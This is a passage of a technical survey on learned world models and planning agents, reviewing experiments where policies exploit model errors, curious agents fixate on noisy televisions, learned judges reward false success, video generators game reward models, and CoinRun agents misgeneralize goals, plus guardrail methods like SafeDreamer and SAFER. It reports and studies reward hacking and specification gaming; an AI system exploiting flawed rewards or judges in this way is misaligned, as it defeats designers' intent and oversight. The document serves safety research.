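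During training, the success rate in the first model kept rising while success in the real environment lagged behind. After the update, the two rates were closer. To test whether the new recordings helped because they were new or only because there were more of them, Jiang and colleagues compared several versions on two groups of simulated tasks, where the original policy succeeded 50.0% of the time. Training in a model built with 1,500 recordings of the original policy raised this to 75.8%. Adding another 1,000 recordings of the same policy raised it to 77.5%. When the extra 1,000 came from the improved policy instead, success reached 82.5%, or 79.7% without the rollouts that start near a failure. The update helped, but most of the improvement came before it.

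In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a similar cycle, with a focus on near misses. For each new task, they collect about 50 successful attempts and 50 that fail by a small margin, such as when a gripper closes just beside a cup. They then test whether the video model predicts the right outcome for a given series of actions. On a real task of placing a cup on a plate, its predictions were right in 90% of cases, compared with 54% when the near misses were left out of its training data.

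The video model also predicts the reward, using the same internal representation it uses to generate the images. Removing reward prediction made the images less accurate, presumably because learning to tell success from failure improves the model's predictions of the details that matter to the task. Other groups use a separate vision-language model to judge the video, which can introduce false rewards of its own.

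Liu and colleagues observed exploitation directly in a task where the robot had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, where it couldn't push properly, because the model predicted the result wrongly. The researchers recorded the policy's real attempts, added them to the training data and repeated the process. Success at pushing the cube rose from 26.7% to 40.0% after the first round and 53.3% after the second. For the cup, the figures were 13.3%, 36.7% and 50.0%. With 30 trials per task, the second round's gain was only four more successes in each case, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

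The policy's success rate in reality had risen in the first round despite the exploitation, so a higher rate doesn't show that a policy has learned only what its designers intended.

### Repairing the model from preferences

Each of these updates requires the robot to act out its mistakes, which is acceptable with a cube and a dustpan but not with a car in traffic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting a world model by having people compare two short sequences simulated by the model and choose the more physically realistic one. People can do this without knowing how to perform the task, since anyone can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall.

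The question has to be which sequence is more realistic. If people were asked which was better at reaching the exit of a maze, they might choose the one with a shortcut through the wall, and training on their answers would reinforce the error.

The method scores a sequence σ by the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigns to it,

ℓ(σ) = Σ log T̂(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

and predicts that a person will prefer sequence σ⁰ to σ¹ with probability

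P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(σ⁰) − ℓ(σ¹)))

Training then adjusts the world model so that these predictions match people's answers. Suppose a robot walks into a wall, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to it passing through and 0.3 to it stopping. The formula predicts that people comparing these two outcomes will call stopping more realistic with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. When they choose stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through.

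Each answer carries so little information that the basic method needed about a million of them to learn a simple world from scratch as well as ordinary training did from 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW therefore starts from a pretrained model and asks mainly about situations where the models in an ensemble disagree. In mazes of four sizes, the pretrained models predicted between 83.8% and 87.9% of steps correctly. After 1,600 answers, RENEW raised this to between 94.4% and 97.2%, compared with between 89.7% and 93.2% for the same number of answers about randomly chosen situations. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while random questions made it worse.

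In these tests, a program that knew the true rules gave the answers. People would make mistakes, and would probably miss the small errors in depth and contact that PlayWorld's policies exploited. RENEW looks for disagreement within the ensemble, so it would also tend to miss errors that all the models share. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the repaired models' accuracy but did not train policies in them to see whether exploitation became rarer. It might not, because a policy could still exploit the errors in a model that predicts 97% of steps correctly.

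### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4's policy completed a long task without any such repairs. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained this agent to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The task requires gathering wood, making tools, and mining stone and iron, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The world model learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and the policy then practised inside it. The agent did not play the real game until the final test, where it became the first to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings.

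It did so in 0.7% of its games, and it made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. These rates are low, but a policy that relied on errors in its model could hardly have completed so many steps in the real game even once. The policy had less opportunity to find such errors because training penalised it for departing far from the human players' behaviour, as Yin and colleagues recommend for robots. The model also learned from far more experience than PlayWorld's comparison model, which was trained on six hours of demonstrations. However, Minecraft's rules are the same in every game, while the cups, towels and floors that a robot encounters vary.

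## Experiments with flawed intrinsic costs and learned critics

Even an agent whose predictions are correct will do the wrong thing if its cost doesn't measure what its designers want. Researchers have found this flaw in hand-written drives, learned measures of success, distances to a goal image and learned critics. Many of these experiments used policies that learned from rewards by trial and error, so not all of the results apply to planners.

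### The curious agent and the television

Curiosity is one of the drives LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost, and the simplest way to write it is to reward the agent for whatever its world model predicts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

r = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_t+1)‖²

where φ(x) is a compressed version of the image x and f is the model's prediction of it. As the model gets to know a place, the reward there falls and the agent moves on.

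Curiosity worked surprisingly well as the only reward for agents in 54 simulated environments. With one way of compressing the images, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. They also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, they had no reason to win points, and they kept the ball in play for longer and longer until the rallies broke the game's emulator.

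Burda and colleagues showed the drive's weakness using a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest one. Agents with only that reward never found the room, while agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the room consistently.

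A television showing random noise attracts such an agent because no amount of learning removes the prediction error. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which half the squares display 200 random black or white pixels. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the distance between the prediction and the screen stays at

√200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07

An agent rewarded for prediction error would get its highest curiosity reward from random noise, even with a perfect model, because noise stays unpredictable while the error elsewhere can fall towards zero. Its designers wanted the reward to make it learn, but the agent is also rewarded for surprises that teach it nothing.

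Burda and colleagues point out that a model too simple for its surroundings, or sensors that miss part of the state, can have the same effect as real randomness. A coffee robot with this drive might spend its day watching a washing machine instead of making coffee.

An encoder that discards unpredictable details, as LeCun intends his to do, should help. One of the encoders in the maze experiment had learned to keep mainly what the agent's actions affect, which would normally exclude a television. But this agent could change the channel, so the noise depended on its actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control.

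### Repairs to curiosity

Later in 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues) changed what the agent has to predict. A second network with fixed random weights converts each image into a list of numbers, and the agent tries to predict those numbers from the same image. The right answer never depends on chance, so the error is high mainly for unfamiliar images. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. A screen of static can still look unfamiliar to this agent because no two frames are alike.

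The same work describes another way to get a reward wrong. The researchers calculated the curiosity reward as though the game never ended, so that the risk of losing a life wouldn't stop the agent from exploring. If they had calculated the reward from the game's own points the same way, the agent could have collected an early reward, died and collected it again, forever.

Other repairs try to separate what the agent could learn from what it never will. One subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise from the prediction error. Another rewards disagreement within an ensemble of models, which fades once all the models have learned to predict the average of the noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, object that such methods need a great deal of experience before they can filter out the noise. Their own method rewards improvement:

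r = (expected error before the last update) − (error now)

Both errors are on a logarithmic scale. At the television, the error is the same before and after an update, so the reward is about zero. In a new room that the model is learning to predict, the reward is positive. In tests with added noise, the method explored more of a 3D maze than its competitors and scored higher in Atari games. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration near such noise as an open problem.

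Ensemble disagreement is the easiest of these measures for a planner to use, because the planner can compute it for a state it has only imagined. MOReL uses the same quantity for the opposite purpose, ending an imagined sequence when the models disagree too much.

### When a learned judge sees success too early

Nobody can write a formula that detects from raw camera images whether a lid is on a pot. Developers therefore increasingly use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to classify whether a video shows that a robot has completed its task. The model's output becomes the reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Byrnes's prosociality classifier would work similarly, but it would detect kindness instead of task completion.

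*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) trained a policy with such a judge on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task where a robot arm must fit a nut onto a peg. The judge's reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The judge often scored an attempt as successful while the arm was still lifting the nut, and the policy learned to produce scenes that earned this false reward. The policy acted directly in the simulator, so errors in a world model did not contribute to the failure.

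The researchers tested the judge on a second task, placing a can in a bin, using clips of successful demonstrations cut off at different points. The judge correctly classified every clip of a completed task, but it also classified 26.1% of the clips that ended too early as successes.

An error rate of that size is especially harmful early in training, because a new policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the policy completes the task in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge approves all 10 successes and 26.1% of the 990 failures. About 258 of the policy's 268 rewards, or 96%, are then undeserved. A judge that misses some successes is less harmful, because the rewards it does give still go to the right behaviour.

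The repair that Gumbsch and colleagues propose is to rewrite the judge's instructions before training starts. A second vision-language model sees examples of the judge's mistakes on three demonstrations and suggests a new description of the task. The method keeps the new description if it raises the score

(share of failures recognised) + 0.01 × (share of successes recognised)

For the can, the original description scores 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The best description found scores 1.007 because it eliminated the false positives, although the judge recognised only 68.8% of the successes. A description that made the judge reject everything would still score 1.000, but a policy could learn nothing from it. The search sometimes got stuck on such descriptions, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points.

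The rewritten instructions raised success rates on four simulated tasks by up to 40%. On a physical robot putting a lid on a pot, the policy did as well as one trained with a hand-made success test. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original judge. Some of the best instructions were factually wrong. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because it looked red to the judge when the gripper was close to it. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that instructions fitted to so few demonstrations may fail when the lighting or the camera changes. They also tested the instructions only on successful demonstrations before training, so a policy could still find a very different scene that the judge wrongly counts as success.

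### Convincing videos of nothing happening

A flawed reward can also damage a world model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, studied video generators that predict how a robot will carry out an instruction. Developers can improve these generators by rewarding good videos, but the usual reward models come from general video generation. When the researchers trained with two of them, the rewards stayed within a narrow range and the videos hardly improved. Looking at individual videos, they found four ways to get a good score without showing the task done properly:

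- **Hiding the action.** Blur, shadow or an object in front of the camera concealed physical mistakes. One such video scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.
- **Hardly moving.** A nearly static robot makes few visible errors.
- **Simplifying the background.** An emptier scene leaves less to get wrong.
- **Breaking physical laws.** The video appeared to follow the instruction, but through impossible movements. One scored 3 out of 5 for physics.

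If developers rewarded a world model for such videos, it would learn to predict successes that wouldn't happen, and a planner using it would rely on those wrong predictions.

Li and colleagues built a more careful judge. It first describes what happens in the video without knowing the instruction, so that it is less likely to see what the instruction asked for. It then compares the description with a fixed list of requirements, rechecks doubtful frames and gives marks for the task (T), the physics (P) and the visual quality (V):

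R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

This sum can still score a complete failure above partial progress. A flawless video in which the robot fails completely has T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, and scores 0.30. A mildly blurred video that shows partial progress but has major physical defects has T = 0.45, P = 0.25 and V = 0.8, and scores 0.28. A final rule therefore sets the judge's reward to zero whenever the evidence shows that the task failed or something essential is not visible in the video.

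The final rule accounted for most of the improvement. Both standard reward models gave positive scores to all 60 clips that deserved no reward, although this test is harsh on graded scores, which seldom reach zero. Without the final rule, the new judge rewarded 48 of these clips when it ran on one underlying AI model and 51 when it ran on another. With the rule, it rewarded 0 and 3, and at most one of 20 clips showing real progress lost its reward.

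An automatic system labeled these clips. The researchers had also revised their judge 16 times using the same videos, so it would probably make more mistakes on new ones. Training three video generators with the judge raised their scores on questions about robot videos by 0.8 to 3.1 points out of 100.

### States that are close in the representation and far apart in the task

Many planners use only the squared distance between a predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image as their cost, with no hand-written intrinsic cost or learned critic. This distance adds up the squared differences in every number of the latent state, so numbers that vary widely affect it much more than numbers that barely change, regardless of which ones matter to the task.

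Suppose one number in the coffee robot's latent state represents the curtains and another the tilt of the mug. Plan A delivers the mug upright, but the curtains are open and in the goal photograph they are closed. Plan B tips the mug over with the curtains closed. If opening the curtains changes their number by 0.5 and tipping the mug changes its number by 0.1, the costs are

plan A: 0.5² = 0.25 and plan B: 0.1² = 0.01

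The planner chooses B. The encoder has kept the tilt well enough that a small network could read it from the latent state without error, but the tilt hardly affects the cost. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes what information a latent state contains from whether distances between latent states rank plans correctly.

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, proved that the two can come apart almost completely. In their example, k of the d numbers in a latent state encode everything relevant to the task. The others are independent of the task and vary with a standard deviation of 1, while the k relevant ones have a standard deviation of α. The correlation between latent distance and task distance, both squared, is then

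ρ = 1 / √(1 + (d − k)/(α⁴k))

Suppose a latent state has 192 numbers, as in *LeWorldModel*, and three of them describe an object's position and angle. Even if these three vary as much as the rest (α = 1), the correlation is only 0.125. If they vary half as much, it falls to about 0.03. *LeWorldModel*'s training pushes latent states to spread equally in all directions, which may allow the many irrelevant numbers to outweigh the few relevant ones.

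To see whether this happens in practice, Hu and colleagues compared latent distances with real differences in task state for pairs of recorded images. They also trained a new version of *LeWorldModel* with SCALE, a method that adds a penalty of one minus the correlation between the two distances. The table gives the rank correlations for the original models, and the percentage of tasks solved with a variant of the cross-entropy method. A rank correlation of 1 means both distances put the pairs in the same order.

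| Task | Correlation, *LeWorldModel* | Correlation, DINO-WM | Solved, *LeWorldModel* | Solved, with SCALE | Solved, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 51.7 |
| Two-jointed arm | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| Move a cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| Two rooms | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5 | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| Maze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 90.4 |

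SCALE helped on every task. For comparison, the researchers trained another version to make the task state easy to read from the latent state, without directly changing the distances. That version improved less consistently and did worse than the original in the maze, so making the information available was not enough to help on every task.

A better cost doesn't guarantee better planning. DINO-WM's distances matched the block task far better than *LeWorldModel*'s, but it solved fewer of the problems. Its prediction error on that task was about eight times *LeWorldModel*'s, relative to the typical distance between each model's latent states. *LeWorldModel* also solved 64.3% of the cube problems even though its distances had zero correlation with that task. Correlations over all pairs of images, most of them far apart, evidently don't capture everything a planner needs from its cost.

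SCALE also requires someone to choose which quantities matter and to record them during training. Hu and colleagues took theirs from a simulator.

### Separating a bad distance from a bad prediction

A planner that scores plans by their latent distance to the goal can pick the wrong plan because its predictions are inaccurate or because the distance is a poor measure of progress. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) tested the distance alone by encoding real images from a two-room environment, instead of using predicted states, and plotting their latent distance to the goal against the length of the real route. For *LeWorldModel*, DINO-WM and a third model, the curve flattened as the route got longer. Far from the goal, a step forward and a step back therefore had nearly the same cost, and better predictions would not change this.

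*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports a study that kept the encoder and replaced only the cost for *LeWorldModel* and another model in two navigation environments. Latent distance ranked the candidate plans incorrectly, and replacing it with a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was corrected the ranking.

When only a small part of the image moves, a planner's costs can be almost unrelated to the true costs. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) drew 64 random plans in each of 30 scenes and compared the planner's costs with the simulator's. For *LeWorldModel*, the rank correlation was −0.02, so the planner's ranking was no better than chance. Adding a training task, recovering the robot's action from two successive latent states, raised the correlation to 0.84. Applying the task only to the encoder's states gave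 0.88, while applying it only to the predictor's gave 0.03, which suggests that the representation had been the main problem. On harder scenes, where the random plans barely moved the object, the model trained with the extra task reached only 0.12.

Other results involve both faults. *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the four plans that *LeWorldModel* ranked highest in each of 96 block-pushing situations. Among pairs of one successful and one failing plan from the same situation, the model ranked the failing plan higher in 49.0%, which is close to chance. For a second model, the figure was 38.2%. The paper also compared each plan's predicted latent distance with the latent distance measured after running the plan in the simulator. The correlation between the two fell from 0.90 across all candidates to 0.11 among the top four. Much of the misordering therefore came from small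 prediction errors, which matter most when plans are nearly equal.

*D-JEPA* learns from the outcomes of executed plans which of several candidates tends to succeed, so it can correct the ranking without identifying the fault that caused the error. On a physical robot arm, with the same planner proposing the plans, it raised the success rate from 64% to 81% in 100 trials of pushing a block and stacking cubes. Each model's original ranking was usually good in these tests, and it placed a failing plan above an available successful one in only 8 of the 96 simulated situations.

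### The coin at the end of the level

A learned critic can acquire a wrong goal even when every reward in its training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of what it calls goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

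Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but during training the agent could earn it either by seeking the coin or by going right, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

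Three other games gave similar results:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

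Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were seeking some reward with how probable the path would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point.

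More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In the cheese maze, the agent kept relying on the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. This fix works only if the designers know which two things coincide in their training data.

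### What the critic had learned

The CoinRun agents had a critic, which estimated future reward during training, and a separate policy, which chose the actions. Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic's estimates depended on by giving it 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

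The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The policy went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, but neither had learned to pursue the coin.

These agents were model-free, so they had no world model and did no planning. The explanation for their failure still applies to LeCun's critic, which learns to predict recorded intrinsic costs. If low costs always occurred beside a wall in the critic's training data, it could not learn from that data whether the wall affected the cost.

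The critic in CoinRun affected behaviour only by training the policy, whereas LeCun's planner uses its critic at every decision. A planner with the CoinRun critic would presumably stop at the wall instead of walking through it. The CoinRun policy's error is better evidence about LeCun's fast Mode 1, in which a policy acts without planning.

The planner also computes the intrinsic cost of each state it predicts. If it looks ten steps ahead and the coin is five steps away, the intrinsic cost would account for the coin even though the critic doesn't. If the coin is 50 steps away, the planner would have only the critic to guide it and would head for the wall. A correct intrinsic cost protects against a bad critic only within the planning horizon. A planner such as *LeWorldModel*'s, which has no critic, can't fail in this way, although it has the problems of latent distance.

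Researchers could test this by training a critic on levels with the coin at the end, giving that critic to a planner with an accurate model, then moving the coin and varying how far ahead the planner looks.

### Judging imagined behaviour before the agent acts

A flawed reward function is much less dangerous if people find the flaw before the agent acts on it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2020) proposes a way to do this. Its method, ReQueST, uses a world model to produce imagined behaviour, asks a person to rate it, and trains a reward model on the ratings. The agent doesn't have to act in the real environment while it learns what people want.

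The method deliberately searches for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

1. Behaviour that the reward model rates highly, which reveals false positives.
2. Behaviour that it rates poorly, which reveals what it wrongly rejects and provides examples of unsafe states.
3. Behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.
4. Behaviour unlike anything the person has rated so far.

The first kind directly addresses Byrnes's worry about adversarial search. If a frozen classifier would give its top score to a film of strange textures, a search for high scores during training may find the film, and a person can mark it as worthless. The developers then retrain the classifier and search again. Because they search for high scores as the agent does, they are more likely to find the errors it would exploit than if they collected ratings of ordinary scenes.

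Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game, using programs in place of human raters. The reward models transferred to new starting conditions better than those from earlier methods, and ReQueST corrected reward hacking before the agent was deployed. In a follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz and colleagues used real people to record safe behaviour for the world model and to rate the imagined videos. Their agent had to collect objects in a first-person 3D environment, and it behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as an agent trained by standard reinforcement learning.

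The method can correct only problems that the world model can predict. If the coffee robot's model never predicts a spill, no rater will see one, and the reward model won't learn that spills are bad. Raters also need to be able to view the predictions. *LeWorldModel* predicts latent states, not images, so its developers would have to train a separate network to turn them into pictures, and that network might leave out the detail a rater would have objected to. A longer search at decision time can also find behaviour that the search during training never found.

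## Experiments with guardrail costs and safety constraints

In slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun describes a search for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". "Subject to" suggests a limit that no plan may break, although his earlier formula adds the guardrails to the task cost. Researchers have tested guardrails with learned models both as strict limits and as added costs.

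### Weighted costs and hard limits

Suppose the coffee robot can take a short route close to a toddler or a detour around the table. The short route has a task cost T of 2 and a guardrail cost G of 3, while the detour has a T of 6 and a G of 0. With a weighted guardrail, the planner minimises T + wG, where w is a weight the designers choose. With a hard limit, it minimises T among plans with a G of at most 1. The results table also includes the case where a chair partly blocks the detour and raises its T to 10.

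| Guardrail | Short route | Detour | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 | Short route |
| Weight 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 6 | Detour |
| Weight 2, chair in the way | 2 + 6 = 8 | 10 | Short route |
| Hard limit | ruled out | 6 | Detour |
| Hard limit, chair in the way | ruled out | 10 | Detour |

Doubling the weight on a guardrail cost makes the planner accept a longer detour to avoid a toddler, but at any weight, a large enough gain on the task still outweighs the guardrail. A hard limit prevents this tradeoff, but it can leave the planner with no permitted plan, so designers also have to provide a fallback such as stopping.

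A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes limits on average cost, limits on the probability of an accident, and rules that every run must obey. Suppose the robot scalds someone on one errand in 1,000, at a cost of 100. Its average cost of 0.1 per errand satisfies a limit of 0.5, and its accident rate satisfies a rule that allows accidents on 1% of errands, so only a rule that applies to every run would exclude the scalding.

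### SafeDreamer

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added safety costs to a Dreamer agent and cited LeCun's architecture as a precedent. The agent receives a reward for its task and a separate safety cost for events such as hitting an obstacle. Its world model learns to predict both from the latent state. Separate critics estimate future reward and future safety cost.

One version of the agent plans before each action:

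1. Draw 500 action sequences and run each through the world model for 15 steps.
2. Add up each sequence's predicted safety cost and scale the total to the length of a whole episode.
3. Set aside the sequences whose scaled cost is below the limit.
4. If there are enough of these, keep the ones with the highest predicted reward. If there are too few, keep the sequences with the lowest predicted safety cost, whether or not they meet the limit.
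5. Draw new sequences around the ones kept, and repeat for six rounds.

The scaled cost is

(predicted cost over H steps / H) × L

where H is the planning horizon and L the length of an episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, one predicted collision with a cost of 1 scales up to about 67. The limit was 2, so a plan with a confidently predicted collision fails the test. Huang and colleagues did not set the limit to zero because the learned cost model gives even completely safe states a slightly positive cost, and no plan would have passed.

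Two other versions use a Lagrange multiplier, which is a guardrail weight that adjusts itself. The agent maximises reward minus λ times the safety cost, and λ changes with how well the agent is keeping to its limit. In the version that trains a policy in imagination, the rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(C − b))

where C is the predicted safety cost, b the limit and μ a step size. With λ = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and b = 2, a predicted cost of 5 raises λ to 0.8. If the policy then becomes more careful and its predicted cost falls to 1, λ drops to 0.7. The designers choose a limit and let training find the weight that meets it.

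This rule depends on the model because C comes from imagined behaviour. If the model never predicted collisions, λ would fall to zero however often the agent crashed. The planning version with a multiplier avoids this problem by adjusting λ using the safety cost of real episodes.

Huang and colleagues tested the agents on Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons among obstacles. On five tasks with only camera images as input, the policy version got about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent with a world model, with a 94.3% lower safety cost. On two of these tasks, it also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which does not account for safety costs. The table gives results for three driving tasks, one of which, FormulaOne, is from Safety-Gymnasium.

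| Task | Agent | Task result | Safety cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | reward 32.2 | 56.4 |
| FormulaOne | *SafeDreamer* | reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | reward 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | *SafeDreamer* | reward 763.1 | 0.04 |
| MetaDrive | Model-free policy with a shaped reward | arrives in 72% of runs | 14.1 |
| MetaDrive | *SafeDreamer* | arrives in 100% of runs | 2.2 |

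In Car-Racing, where the safety cost counts skids, the agent avoided nearly all skids and lost less than 2% of its reward. In FormulaOne, avoiding barriers reduced its reward by about a fifth.

One comparison agent planned with the real simulator, so its predictions were perfect, but it still struggled to stay safe on a task with moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its 15-step horizon and its lack of a critic for safety costs. A guardrail on predicted states can't rule out a collision that happens after the last predicted state.

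When the researchers stopped training the model to reconstruct camera images from its latent state, the agent's safety cost no longer fell. They suggest that models that reconstruct images well also predict costs well. JEPA models such as *LeWorldModel* don't reconstruct images, so designers would need to check that the latent states contain enough information to predict costs.

### SAFER

*SafeDreamer* learned to recognize collisions by having them, but a car can't learn that way on public roads. Recordings of good drivers contain few accidents to learn from, so Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) staged failures in the CARLA driving simulator for their study *SAFER*.

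Most of the bad driving came from 13 partly trained versions of a driving program, with random noise added to their actions. The researchers also scripted two mistakes, braking when the car should start moving and braking late for a hazard. They triggered the late braking only when the car could still stop in time. They let each drive continue long enough to record its consequences. An expert, a fully trained driving program, labelled every state with the action it would have taken and an estimate of the state's value. The resulting 22 million steps included 30,566 collisions.

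Qu and colleagues trained a network on these collisions to predict the probability that a planned series of actions would end in a crash. Drivers often brake hard just before a crash, so such a network could learn that braking leads to crashes. They therefore added a training term that penalised the network whenever harder braking raised its predicted risk.

The planner looks 1.6 seconds ahead in 16 steps and maximises

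predicted return − 50 × ρ

where ρ is the average, over the 16 steps, of the predicted probability that a collision has already happened. This is a weighted guardrail. A collision predicted with certainty from the first step costs 50 points, about the whole return of a good plan. If the model predicts a certain collision only for the last four steps, ρ is 0.25 and the penalty is 12.5 points, which a sufficiently attractive plan could outweigh. The return itself also includes a penalty for collisions.

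Finally, the planner drove in the simulator for a million steps, about 28 hours. As it drove, the researchers refitted the model's predictions of dynamics, reward and collision risk on a mix of the old data and new data from the states the planner reached.

The table shows how each addition changed the results on 76 routes, each driven three times. The driving score, which has a maximum of 1, combines route progress with penalties for accidents and broken traffic rules. The last three columns give events per 100 km.

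| System | Driving score | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert, no planning | 0.65 | 27.9 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Planning without the collision penalty | 0.62 | 31.7 | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| Planning with the penalty | 0.70 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Refitting only the dynamics | 0.72 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 1.0 |
| Refitting reward and risk as well | 0.77 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
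| Retraining with more pedestrian data | 0.80 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

Planning alone did not significantly change the driving score, and the car ran four times as many red lights. The penalty cut pedestrian collisions by more than a third but had little effect on collisions with vehicles. Refitting reduced both kinds of collision, but the driving score improved significantly only when the collision predictor and reward were refitted along with the dynamics. The benefit did not extend to two towns where the planner had not driven during refitting.

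Even the final system hit a pedestrian about once every 18 km, despite receiving an exact overhead map from the simulator instead of camera images. It also had no clear advantage over DreamerV3, which Qu and colleagues trained on the same recordings. DreamerV3's driving score of 0.82 was not significantly different from the final system's, and it hit a pedestrian about once every 90 km. Its reward penalised collisions, but it had no separate collision penalty. The staged failures may therefore have contributed as much to safety as the guardrail did.

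*SAFER* crashed in 31.4% of runs on a second simulator, where another car deliberately cut into its path. DreamerV3 crashed in 44.3%, and the best competing method in 25.1%.

### How a guardrail inherits the model's errors

Qu and colleagues also checked whether their collision predictor gave warning before a crash. On recorded crashes from the staged data, the predicted probability of a collision exceeded 0.5 in 95% to 97% of cases during the last second. They then examined 68 collisions that the final system had caused. In the 1.6 seconds before impact, the predicted probability exceeded 0.5 in only 4% of the collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians.

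The way the planner selects actions can explain much of this drop. When the model predicts a collision, the planner usually chooses a different action, so the remaining collisions are mostly ones the model failed to predict. The comparison isn't exact, because the recorded crashes came from the training data and the researchers tested an earlier version of the predictor on them. But it shows why a guardrail's accuracy on recorded accidents can greatly overstate the protection it gives a planner.

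In the moments before the system's own collisions, the median predicted probability of a collision stayed below 0.02, which lowers a plan's score by at most about one point. The predictor still usually assigned a higher risk to these moments than to ordinary driving, so a separate alarm with a much lower threshold might have flagged some of them.

A constraint checked on predicted states holds for the real ones only if the predictions are accurate enough. Suppose the coffee robot must stay at least 20 cm from the toddler, and its predicted distances are wrong by at most 15 cm. Designers can require a predicted distance of at least 35 cm, which keeps the real distance at 20 cm or more. If the error can reach 30 cm on a wet floor, the same rule allows the robot to come as close as 5 cm. Boney and colleagues' chemical reactor exceeded its pressure limit for this reason.

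Designers therefore need to know how large the error can be. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested ways of estimating it with latent safety filters. Such a filter uses a learned value V(z) to estimate how close the robot will come to failure from latent state z if it acts as safely as it can. A safety policy takes over if an action is predicted to lead to a state where V is below a threshold.

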